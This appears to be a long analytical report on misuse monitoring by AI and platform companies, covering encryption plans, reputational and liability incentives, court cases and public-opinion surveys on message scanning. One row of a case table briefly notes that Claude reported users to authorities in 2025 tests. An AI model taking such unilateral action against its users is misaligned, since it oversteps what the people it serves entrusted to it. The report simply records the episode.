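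Privilege would do little to limit misuse monitoring. It restricts what courts and police can demand, so OpenAI could keep scanning chats, reading the flagged ones and banning users. Whether it could still make referrals would depend on how lawmakers wrote the exceptions. The proposal would also help OpenAI, which was then resisting the *New York Times*'s demand for users' conversations as evidence in a copyright case. *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, a legal commentary, uses that dispute to illustrate why the company wants such a rule. The proposal could still be a good idea, because people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce have an interest in keeping the answers out of court.

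In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney–client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users wrote and disclose it to the authorities. By that reasoning, a company weakens its users' claim to confidentiality when it reserves the right to report them.

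OpenAI's other idea is to encrypt the chats. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "very serious" about it but had no timeline, according to *Encrypted ChatGPT?* (Servan-Schreiber, 2025), a post for a company that sells private AI services. Axios reported that OpenAI was considering starting with temporary chats. At the time, a court order in the copyright case required it to keep even those.

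Encrypting a chatbot is harder than encrypting a messaging app because OpenAI's model has to read each message. ChatGPT's long-term memory also depends on access to stored chats. An encrypted ChatGPT would therefore probably need sealed servers like Apple's, and saved conversations would need to be encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

In November 2025, OpenAI said that its "long-term roadmap" included client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts messages before sending them. It said this would keep chats private from everyone, "even OpenAI". It also said that it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and that a small, vetted team might see cases of serious misuse. Chats can be private from OpenAI and still reach that team only if the software can release a conversation that staff otherwise cannot open. Apple's abandoned photo-matching system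 had such a mechanism, and critics could again object that the company or a government might change what triggers a release.

A year later, OpenAI had moved faster for businesses than for consumers. It previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 but left the data settings of consumer plans unchanged. Fortune (2026) reported that month that ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the user's computer by default. OpenAI therefore holds less data in the long run, but the text must still go to a model on its servers, where the company can check it.

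### What each design can find

The table compares these designs with ordinary monitoring, assuming that each design works as its makers describe. "Sealed servers" means a service like Apple's, which keeps no chats and does not identify who sent a request.

| Design | A single dangerous request | A slow build-up over weeks | A campaign across many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs and human review | Yes, if a classifier flags it | Yes, while the records last | Yes, if someone compares the accounts |
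| Clio with its full privacy settings | No | No | Shows the pattern but not the accounts |
| Clio with its safety settings | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, and staff can trace the accounts |
| Sealed servers | Software can block it, but nobody can investigate | No | No |
| Zero data retention with separate checks on each request | Software can block it and keep a record of the flag | Only if several requests trigger flags | Only if the flags show a pattern |
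| Records held by the customer, with automated checks | Yes, and the customer investigates | Yes, while the records last | Yes within one customer's accounts, but harder between customers |

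## Do reputational costs make developers weaken or hide their monitoring?

Critics can attack a company for monitoring its users as soon as it announces the practice. They seldom attack a company for failing to look for harm, because usually nobody learns what it would have found. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to monitor less, or to say less about its monitoring, even when the monitoring prevents more harm than it causes. After the backlash to Apple's photo-scanning plan in August 2021, even a well-meaning manager might decide that a similar plan wasn't worth the trouble.

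### A model with invented numbers

This model uses made-up numbers to compare what one company would expect to lose each year if it monitored openly, monitored without telling users, or did not monitor. Each entry is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. "Exposure" means that the public discovers undisclosed monitoring. A "missed disaster" is an attack by a user that people blame the company for failing to prevent.

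| Invented yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Open monitoring | Undisclosed monitoring | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash | 30% × 100 = 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure | 0 | 10% × 200 = 20 | 0 |
| Missed disaster | 2% × 500 = 10 | 2% × 500 = 10 | 5% × 300 = 15 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 15 |

If a company hides its monitoring and is found out, its reputation suffers more than it would from a backlash against open monitoring, because the company also looks dishonest. A disaster that the company fails to prevent also hurts it more if it was monitoring, because plaintiffs can point to a warning that its staff saw, as they do in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

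With these numbers, not monitoring is the company's cheapest option, although it makes a disaster two and a half times as likely. Open monitoring becomes the cheapest only if the chance of a backlash falls from 30% to below 5%.

Liability can also change the choice. Suppose courts made a company that did not monitor pay $900 million for a disaster instead of $300 million. Not monitoring would then cost $45 million a year, and undisclosed monitoring would be cheapest at $30 million. If the chance of exposure also doubled to 20%, undisclosed monitoring would cost $50 million and open monitoring would be cheapest at $40 million. Liability alone may therefore push a company to monitor secretly, and leaks, whistleblowers or disclosure laws are needed to make openness the better choice.

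The company's losses are also much smaller than everyone else's. If a disaster did $3 billion of harm in total, monitoring would prevent an average of $90 million of harm a year, while open monitoring would cost the company only $25 million more than doing nothing. A fair comparison would also have to subtract the harm monitoring does to innocent users, which is hard to express in dollars.

The model leaves out what a company spends on monitoring and what it saves by catching spammers, fraudsters and people who resell accounts. Those savings help explain why all large services monitor for something. In practice, a company mostly decides whether to start or stop monitoring for one kind of harm, such as threats of violence, and it saves the least when the victims are strangers to the company.

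### How the cases compare with the claim

| Measure | Charge | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo matching, 2021 | Surveillance | Dropped | Technical objections, and doubts among its staff |
| EU detection orders, 2022 | Surveillance | Governments dropped compulsory scanning and kept voluntary scanning | Legal advice that the orders might violate rights |
| Google's photo scanning, 2022 | Wrongly accusing a father | Kept | A long-established practice on its own servers |
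| Meta's automated searches, 2025 | Censorship | Narrowed | The presidential election, and Zuckerberg's own views |
| Claude's reports to authorities in tests, 2025 | Surveillance | Anthropic kept publishing such tests but withdrew one post | A reputation built on safety |
| OpenAI's police referrals, 2025 | Surveillance | Kept, and later explained more fully | Criticism for missing dangerous users |
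| Discord's age checks, 2026 | Surveillance | Delayed, redesigned and then launched | An earlier data breach, and laws requiring checks |
| OpenAI's referral threshold, 2026 | Failing to warn the police | Expanded to cover more cases | Pressure from Canada's government, and lawsuits |
| Anthropic's 30-day records, 2026 | Exposing confidential data | Redesigned so that customers can hold the records | Competition from OpenAI's system |

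Apple's decision to drop its photo-scanning plan best fits the claim that reputational costs make developers weaken their monitoring. People called the plan surveillance, no government had ordered Apple to drop it, and the company had already done most of the work. Meta also cut back its content moderation, but its critics complained of censorship, and the 2024 election explains the timing better than their criticism does.

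Among AI companies, the clearest retreat followed objections from businesses rather than the public. Anthropic changed its 30-day rule within months, whereas OpenAI kept referring people to the police despite its users' anger in August 2025. Most individual users don't cancel, and those who do can only cancel one at a time, whereas a business can refuse to sign a contract until the terms change.

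None of these companies is known to have started hiding monitoring it had previously described. The closest example is Discord, which deleted a notice about its British age checks.

The table can't show how often backlash succeeds, because it contains only cases that became public. It leaves out any scanner that a company considered and quietly abandoned, which is the kind of success the claim predicts after Apple's experience. It also leaves out monitoring that nobody complained about, such as spam filters and most of the hash matching that Google and Microsoft did before 2021, so it makes monitoring look more controversial than it is. To measure the success rate, a researcher would need a list of proposals from inside several companies, including the ones that never launched.

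Some platforms have recently chosen to keep or regain access to users' messages, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Early in 2026, TikTok announced that it would not introduce end-to-end encryption for direct messages. According to Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram*, TikTok's reason was that encryption would limit its ability to detect harmful activity. Two weeks later, Meta announced it would end encrypted chats on Instagram on 8 May.

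Meta had once promoted encryption under the slogan "the future is private" (Min, 2026, *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing*). *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) described its decision to drop end-to-end encryption from Instagram chats as a reversal on privacy, so Meta evidently accepted some damage to its reputation. But Meta was also on trial in New Mexico over the safety of children on its platforms, and the change was limited, since encryption had been optional on Instagram and Meta kept it on Messenger and WhatsApp.

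### What documents and witnesses reveal about motive

The New Mexico case also produced unusually direct evidence about an earlier decision to reduce what Meta could monitor. In 2019 Zuckerberg announced that the company, then called Facebook, would encrypt its messaging services. According to internal documents described in a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, Monika Bickert, the company's head of content policy, wrote to a colleague that March, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company." She also complained of "gross misstatements of our ability to conduct safety operations".

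A company briefing from February 2019 estimated that if Messenger had been encrypted, the previous year's reports to NCMEC would have fallen by 65%, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million. A later version counted cases in which, with encryption, the company could not have volunteered data to the police, including 600 of child exploitation, 152 of terrorism and nine threatened school shootings.

Meta therefore knew roughly how much it would stop seeing. Zuckerberg promoted the plan on privacy grounds, a year after the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He probably wanted to repair the company's reputation, but he may also have believed in encryption or wanted to compete with other private messaging apps.

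Concern about child safety gave Meta a reason to delay encryption. Meta did not launch default encryption on Messenger until 2023, and Tech Edition's *Meta to remove end-to-end encryption option from Instagram direct messages* quotes Zuckerberg's testimony that safety was "a large part of the reason why it took so long". A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the 2019 warnings led the company to build new protections that work in encrypted chats, such as accounts that stop unknown adults from contacting minors. The 65% estimate doesn't account for any abuse these protections prevented.

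There is also evidence that Meta discouraged its own researchers from finding harm. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave Congress and the press internal studies of how the company's products affected teenagers. Six current and former employees alleged that lawyers then began to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research, according to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, a story from the news agency AFP about researchers' testimony to a Senate committee in September 2025. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that one of the six, Cayce Savage, said she had been told not to study what kinds of harm children faced in virtual reality.

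A month later Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, examined four internal documents from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes advice to "remove" findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them, and to "block" or redesign other studies because of lawsuits. Communications with lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought the advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so.

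Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Business groups sided with Meta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The guide's existence suggests that advice of this general kind is common. In July 2026 an appeals court refused to overturn the order because Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That test is hard to meet, so the refusal is only a limited endorsement of her reasoning.

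The order of events at Meta fits the claim well. Research leaked, the company suffered for it, and lawyers then allegedly had such research cut back. But that research examined harm from Meta's own products, whereas misuse monitoring looks for users who break the rules. The lawyers also seem to have worried more about lawsuits than about reputation. Either fear gives a company the same reason to avoid finding problems, though courts and legislatures can change liability much more easily than they can change public opinion.

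The evidence about OpenAI is much weaker. In 30 lawsuits filed in September 2026, people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators who wanted to call the police. They also allege that the company treated deaths as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand" (Claims Journal, 2026).

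*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one complaint that makes the allegation "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but don't yet have direct proof. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said the investigators report to him, and he denied that public relations played any part in such decisions.

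Emails from June 2025 could settle who made the decision. Even if the plaintiffs are right about Lehane, they would still have to show which kind of bad press he feared. OpenAI could have expected some for calling the police on a user, and worse if the user later killed someone. OpenAI says it considered the user's privacy, and Futurism noted that it was still giving this reason after Altman's apology. Privacy would be an honest reason for caution, but a company worried about its image could also find it convenient to cite.

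### What privacy scandals cost companies

Companies should have little to fear from a backlash if scandals cost them little. Economists estimate this cost with event studies, which compare a company's share price after bad news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found that shares fell by about 0.6% on the day a company's data breach became public, and that the effect soon faded.

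Facebook lost much more after the Cambridge Analytica news in March 2018. Its shares fell about 18% in less than two weeks but recovered by mid-May. They fell again that July, dropping 19% in a day, when the company reported slower growth and predicted higher spending, partly on privacy and security. Users either reacted less than they said they did or came back. In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, 26% of American Facebook users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. Over the same months, the number of people using Facebook each day grew worldwide, although it dipped in Europe.

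There is also no sign that Apple lost many customers over photo scanning. Its quarterly revenue in the last three months of 2021 was its highest up to then, when it had delayed the plan but not cancelled it. Apple's managers probably cared more about the company's reputation for privacy and the opinions of security experts and their own staff than about lost sales. A backlash can therefore influence a company without costing it much money, so its effects are harder to predict from share prices.

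These scandals mostly concerned data that outsiders obtained. The Snowden leaks of 2013 are a closer comparison because they were about surveillance. Technology companies responded by encrypting more, which reduced what they themselves could see, and in 2014 Apple began to lock iPhones so that it could not unlock them for the police. But several companies, including Apple, Facebook and Yahoo, also published their first counts of government data requests in 2013, because staying silent had begun to make them look complicit. A company under suspicion may do better to publish such a count than to hide it, if the count is lower than people imagine.

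### Do AI companies disclose less than they did?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness among AI companies, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder. Of the 100 questions, 55 were completely new and only nine were unchanged. The group of companies was also different.

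The index is even less help on monitoring. Its seven questions about what happens after a model's release were all new, so they can't show whether any company has become more secretive about monitoring. They also cover other matters, such as rewards for finding security flaws. OpenAI scored 71% on these questions, Anthropic 57%, Google 43% and Meta 29%, while xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero. These scores can serve as a baseline for later comparisons.

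Wan and colleagues found a pattern that fits the incentive. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested the risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Good capability results help sell a model, whereas an account of its risks can help someone sue, as Wan and colleagues point out. But total openness scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The researchers concluded that openness depends mostly on how much a company values it, not on pressures common to the whole industry. However, IBM sells to businesses that ask for such information, and it has no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users who might object to what it disclosed.

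The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It rated progress in reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" among the leading companies and "limited" among the rest. Companies publish figures on CSAM, but the public still doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are.

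Some of the companies that suffered most from backlash have nonetheless published more about their monitoring. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic issues reports on misuse of Claude and publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals, police requests and reports to NCMEC. OpenAI began publishing its referrals in October 2026. A company that wanted people to forget about its monitoring would withhold these numbers. However, the companies still choose which numbers to publish, and both had reasons to show that they were acting against dangerous users.

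### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can punish a company more severely than angry users can, and it can object to oversight for a different reason. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military contracts.

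The courts have disagreed about the label. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

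On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the broader warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

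Morse (2026) gives the latest detailed account, dated 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. He expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court takes the case.

Unlike OpenAI's users, who objected to being watched, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on how it could use the company's models, including a limit on surveillance. The dispute still matters for monitoring because of the reasoning that won in September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Misuse monitoring gives a company similar influence,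 because the company may block a request or close an account. A government that wants a supplier with no such influence could also demand that the supplier stop monitoring government users.

The pressure also differs from a public backlash, which usually fades and which a company can reduce by explaining itself or changing a design. The Pentagon wanted a particular concession and could use the law to punish a refusal, so a better explanation was unlikely to help. Anthropic lost the contracts but had not given up its limits, which is evidence that a company can withstand even this kind of pressure. Other developers now know what may happen if they refuse, and one that quietly agreed to drop similar limits would attract much less attention than Anthropic's refusal did.

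### Lawsuits and laws that push towards monitoring

The legal risk of missing a serious threat has risen quickly. Bond counted more than 30 other lawsuits, filed before the September complaints over Tumbler Ridge, that blamed OpenAI and its competitors for suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe and failing to warn people that it could be dangerous. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University.

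A company could avoid the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' main accusation by never reading its users' chats. Florida's suit is harder to avoid this way because a company can fail to warn its customers whether or not it reads their chats. In the model, suits like Florida's make not monitoring less attractive.

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million, at the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* adds that the state asked for an order to stop minors from sending encrypted messages, which would let Meta check what they send. A verdict like this makes it riskier for a company to reassure the public while its internal documents contain warnings, but the company can also avoid that risk by not writing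 the warnings down.

Companies also try to influence their liability. In April 2026, Futurism noted that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some AI-related disasters that kill or injure at least 100 people. Such a law would weaken one of the main financial reasons to look for people planning an attack.

Legislatures have so far mostly required companies to report what they know, as American law does with CSAM. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents focuses on catastrophes and on models that escape control, so it would not cover an ordinary shooting by a user. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report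 them to regulators.

A duty to report without a duty to search can discourage companies from searching, because a company that finds more takes on more work and more legal risk. Legislators could require companies to search, though in the United States that could make convictions harder to win. They could instead require every large provider to publish what it looks for and how many people it bans or refers. Outsiders could then spot an unusually low number, and a company that stopped searching would have to disclose that it had stopped.

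Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines AI companies' safety systems except people who profit from the technology. Incident reports to regulators would partly fix that, but the public may not see them. California keeps the reports it receives confidential, and Partnership on AI found that both new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Confidentiality protects companies from backlash, which makes them more willing to report bad news, but users then have to trust a regulator to notice if the monitoring becomes weaker or too intrusive.

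## Which ways of explaining and disclosing monitoring reduce backlash?

Companies learn what people think of monitoring mostly from those angry enough to complain, who are not typical. In European surveys, most people accept scanning for child abuse and terrorism, even on their own phones, though many of them also worry about misuse. To avoid a backlash, a company has to know which parts of its monitoring people object to and whether a better explanation would change their minds.

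### Does the backlash speak for the public?

The most careful survey, *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 1,062 people in Germany who roughly matched the adult population by age, gender and region. It described software that would automatically search people's files for signs of crime, and varied whether the software searched pictures or text messages, whether it ran on the person's own device or in cloud storage, and whether a law enforcement agency or a private company, such as Apple or Google, investigated suspicious cases. Each participant saw six of the eight combinations and rated each one for five crimes.

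| Crime the software would look for | Average share who approved or somewhat approved |
|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65% |
| Terrorism | 61% |
| Drug trafficking | 51% |
| Tax evasion | 38% |
| Drug use | 33% |

The type of crime mattered far more than any other factor. Most participants would let software search their phones for child abuse, but only a third would let it search for drug use. Like the critics, they evidently dislike function creep, even though they accept the system the critics want to stop.

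Scanning on the device was about as popular as scanning in the cloud. The odds of a more favourable answer were 1.06 times as high for the device, a difference too small to matter. This counts against the explanation that people rejected Apple's plan because the scanning would happen on their phones. Security experts, who led the protest, cared a lot about that difference, but ordinary Germans seem not to have noticed it. The experts may still be right, because the survey did not mention that people can avoid a cloud scanner by switching off cloud storage, and a hypothetical question can't reproduce the feeling that a trusted company has broken its word.

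Participants preferred investigations by a law enforcement agency to those by a private company, with odds of a more favourable answer 1.87 times as high. People who trusted companies were more willing to let companies investigate, but the correlation was modest, at 0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation between trust in the government and approval of investigations by law enforcement was weaker, at 0.16.

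Geierhaas and colleagues did not test different error rates, so their results don't show how many supporters would change their minds on learning that about half the reports reaching Germany's federal police showed nothing criminal. But even among participants who approved of at least one version, 55% already feared misuse and only 18% did not.

A minority can create a backlash. *Chat Control 2.0* (2026) reports a survey that CEDMO, a network of Central European media researchers, ran in nine EU countries early that year. Six in ten people expected the proposed law to improve online safety, while a fifth said they would be willing to protest against it. Fewer people protest than say they will, but if one EU adult in a thousand wrote to a politician, that would still be several hundred thousand letters.

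Majority support also doesn't show that a measure is fair. Geierhaas and colleagues point out that a representative sample is badly suited to giving minorities a voice, and minorities may suffer most if a government misuses a scanner. Such a sample also gives little voice to people whom a company wrongly reports. They will always be a tiny share of the participants, and the others can approve of the system without being harmed by it.

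### How wording makes a majority

For the European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 26,270 adults across the EU and found that 78% supported the law that opponents call Chat Control.

The question gave respondents strong reasons to support the new law. They were told that the temporary exception for voluntary scanning would expire in August 2024, and that without the new law any detection of child abuse in online exchanges "becomes illegal". The question left out the option of extending the exception, which the EU later did. Respondents had also already answered questions about the growing dangers to children online. Nobody told them that companies would search the messages of people under no suspicion, or that software might report innocent messages.

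The same poll contains a sign that this mattered. Two questions earlier, only 55% had said the law should sometimes require companies to act against child abuse, while 41% preferred voluntary action. Yet 78% supported the proposed law, even though it was compulsory. Some people may have liked the promise that scanning orders would be temporary and limited to risky services, but the threat that all detection would end probably also persuaded many who had just chosen the voluntary option.

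The same survey results can be reported as support for detecting child abuse or as concern about privacy. The Commission announced that 96% of Europeans considered the ability to detect child abuse more important than online privacy, or equally important, by adding the 60% who put detection first to the 36% who valued both equally. *Balancing act* (Rughiniş, Vulpe and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and counted that 36% as concerned about privacy, along with the 2% who put privacy first. By that method, 38% of Europeans are concerned about privacy, ranging from about a quarter in Italy to nearly two-thirds in Hungary. Young people were also less willing to put detection first (45% of those aged 18 to 24, compared with 66% of those over 54).

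Critics attacked the poll, especially after the Commission cited it in paid advertisements on X aimed at countries whose governments had not backed the law. One critic sought the documents behind the poll, complained to the European Ombudsman and called the results invalid. The Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission handled a request for public access* settled the dispute over the documents without judging the poll. An earlier paper, Höpner and Jurczyk's *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line*, found leading questions and unbalanced answer options in the Commission's polls from 1995 to 2010. These flaws tended to produce results favourable to European integration.

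Opponents of scanning have commissioned slanted polls too. In 2021 the campaigner Patrick Breyer published a YouGov poll from ten EU countries that asked about searching everyone's messages without suspicion, and 72% were against it. *EU:s Chat Control 2* (2023), a Swedish poll by Novus, states in its introduction that the EU wanted all internet communication to be stored and readable. The Commission had proposed nothing so sweeping, and if respondents got the same description, their answers reveal little about support for the actual proposal.

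| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2021 | Searching everyone's messages without suspicion | 72% against |
| European Commission, 2023 | A law to prevent child abuse online, with temporary detection duties | 78% in favour |
| European Commission, 2023 | Detecting child abuse in encrypted messages on risky services | 83% in favour |
| FRA, 2025 | Encryption of one's own private messages | 77% call it important |

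The last figure is from *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026), a paper by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which added questions to a survey of 26,453 people in November 2025. The question defined encryption as making messages unreadable to everyone except the sender and the receiver, and did not mention crime. If the two polls describe roughly the same public, at least 60% of Europeans both value encryption and want companies to look for child abuse in encrypted messages. Perhaps they would accept client-side scanning as a compromise. More likely, most have never had to choose between the two, since neither poll required them to.

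The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Beyond Buzzwords* describes a survey in four Nordic countries that asked people to choose between scanning and security. Support for scanning fell once the questions said that it would weaken security. The center, which argues for strong encryption, presented this effect as certain. Supporters of scanning dispute that, so the poll also measured how people respond to one side's description.

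Still, wording can't explain all the support. ECPAT (2023), a network of groups fighting the sexual exploitation of children, found that at least three in five adults in every country it surveyed wanted laws requiring companies to find and report child abuse, even on encrypted services. A campaign group's poll deserves suspicion, but Geierhaas and colleagues, who tried to be neutral, found that 65% of Germans supported such scanning, the same share as in an earlier ECPAT poll. German support for scanning against child abuse is probably real and fairly stable, though support for any particular law is much easier to raise or lower.

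### What chatbot users say about their chats

People may feel differently about a chatbot, because many tell it things they would not put in a message to a friend. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said the same of emails. Most doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 27% had used it for mental health support.

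In an experiment within the survey, each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. The researchers randomly varied who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was on a scale from 0 to 100.

Only the safeguards made a clear difference. Ratings were about four points lower if nobody had informed the user than if someone had asked for consent. Ratings fell by two points if the chats still contained identifying details, and by one if the chats were not anonymised. It made no detectable difference whether the chats went to a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was fighting terrorism or personalising advertisements.

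Companies that monitor for misuse can't sensibly ask for consent, since anyone planning a crime would refuse. But participants rated the scenarios in which someone had only informed them almost as highly as those in which someone had asked them. The difference was less than half a point, well within chance. Informing people may therefore provide most of the benefit of asking for their consent.

Notice made people dislike the practice slightly less. Even a scenario with consent, anonymised chats and no identifying details scored only about 41, on the disapproving side of the scale.

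The result about purpose seems to contradict the German survey, in which the type of crime mattered a great deal. Part of the reason may be that participants who read 30 scenarios with seven changing details stop paying attention to each detail. Tran and colleagues also asked about chats that left the company, which is a bigger step than a check by the company's own software. Their sample came from an online panel and had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole. The study is a useful guide to how protective people feel about their chats, but it can't show how many would accept misuse monitoring or a police referral.

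### Does a better description change minds?

Geierhaas and colleagues tested whether criticism or praise of scanning software changes how many people approve of it. All participants read a neutral description of the software. A third then read that critics call it mass surveillance, that governments could easily extend it, and that errors could lead to interrogations and blocked accounts. Another third read that it could solve or prevent serious crimes such as child abuse and terrorism. Approval was 48% among those who read the criticism, 50% among those who read the praise, and 51% among those who read neither.

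These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found no effect in an earlier survey of about 1,000 people, and they strengthened both texts for this one. A survey of this size could miss an effect of a few points, and reading one paragraph has much less influence than seeing weeks of headlines. Still, reading the word "surveillance" evidently doesn't immediately turn people against scanning.

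Descriptions have a larger effect when they change what people think the system does. Shortly after the Snowden leaks, the Pew Research Center (2013), in *Government Surveillance*, randomly varied how it described the American government's collection of phone and email data. Support was 12 percentage points higher when the question mentioned that courts had approved the programme, and nine points higher when it mentioned terrorism. In every version, more people opposed the programme than supported it.

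Pew's respondents were told that a judge had a say in the programme or that it had a particular target, while the Germans heard arguments about a system that stayed the same. A company would therefore probably persuade more people by adding a real limit and describing it than by praising the system it already has. Naming the crime has an even larger effect. If a company tells users it looks for "harmful content", some will imagine child abuse and others drug use, and in Germany the gap between those two was 32 points.

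Companies also have to decide how prominently to mention human readers. The FRA survey suggests this is a sensitive point, because 47% of Europeans worry about businesses accessing their private messages without permission, while 37% worry about the police doing so. The figure for the police ranges from 11% in Sweden to 58% in Poland, so the same explanation may reassure people in Sweden and alarm people in Poland.

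*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal saw a case of a social media platform deleting a comment. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision, and how the platform explained it. Participants considered the algorithm more transparent than the human moderator, especially if the platform gave no explanation, which complicates the common assumption that people prefer human judgement. But the deleted comment was public. Someone whose private confession triggers a flag may be glad that only software has seen it, and still want a person to check before the company calls the police.

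### Explanations, warnings and appeals

Gonçalves and colleagues also found that merely sending users to the community guidelines, a common kind of explanation, backfires. Users considered the deletion less fair and trusted the moderator less. A link to a long list of rules leaves people to work out for themselves what they did wrong.

Specific explanations seem to help. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. More than a third did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

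People who already felt fairly treated may remember explanations better, so it is useful to look at behaviour as well. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts. After users received explanations, moderators were less likely to remove their later posts. Explanations from automated tools worked about as well as those from people, which matters for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The study was observational, and communities that explain removals may differ from others in other ways.

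The evidence for telling people the rules in advance is stronger. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) reports a randomised experiment in 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science community. Some discussions had a notice at the top stating the rules and saying that moderators enforce them. In those discussions, newcomers were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number who took part was 70% higher on average. The reminder of enforcement drew newcomers in rather than frightening them away, perhaps because they expected less harassment.

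Chatbot users don't have this reason to welcome the reminder, because nobody else is in the conversation to harass them. The Reddit result is therefore poor evidence that a similar notice in ChatGPT would make people feel safer. The notice might have the chilling effect that Penney found on Wikipedia. A company could test this by showing the notice to a random sample of users and comparing how often they later ask about health or the law with how often users who didn't see it do.

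*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) asked participants to imagine that Facebook's software had suspended an account, and offered them different ways to appeal. None of these made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy to them than having no appeal at all. In their written appeals, people often objected to automated moderation itself, which changing the appeal form cannot resolve.

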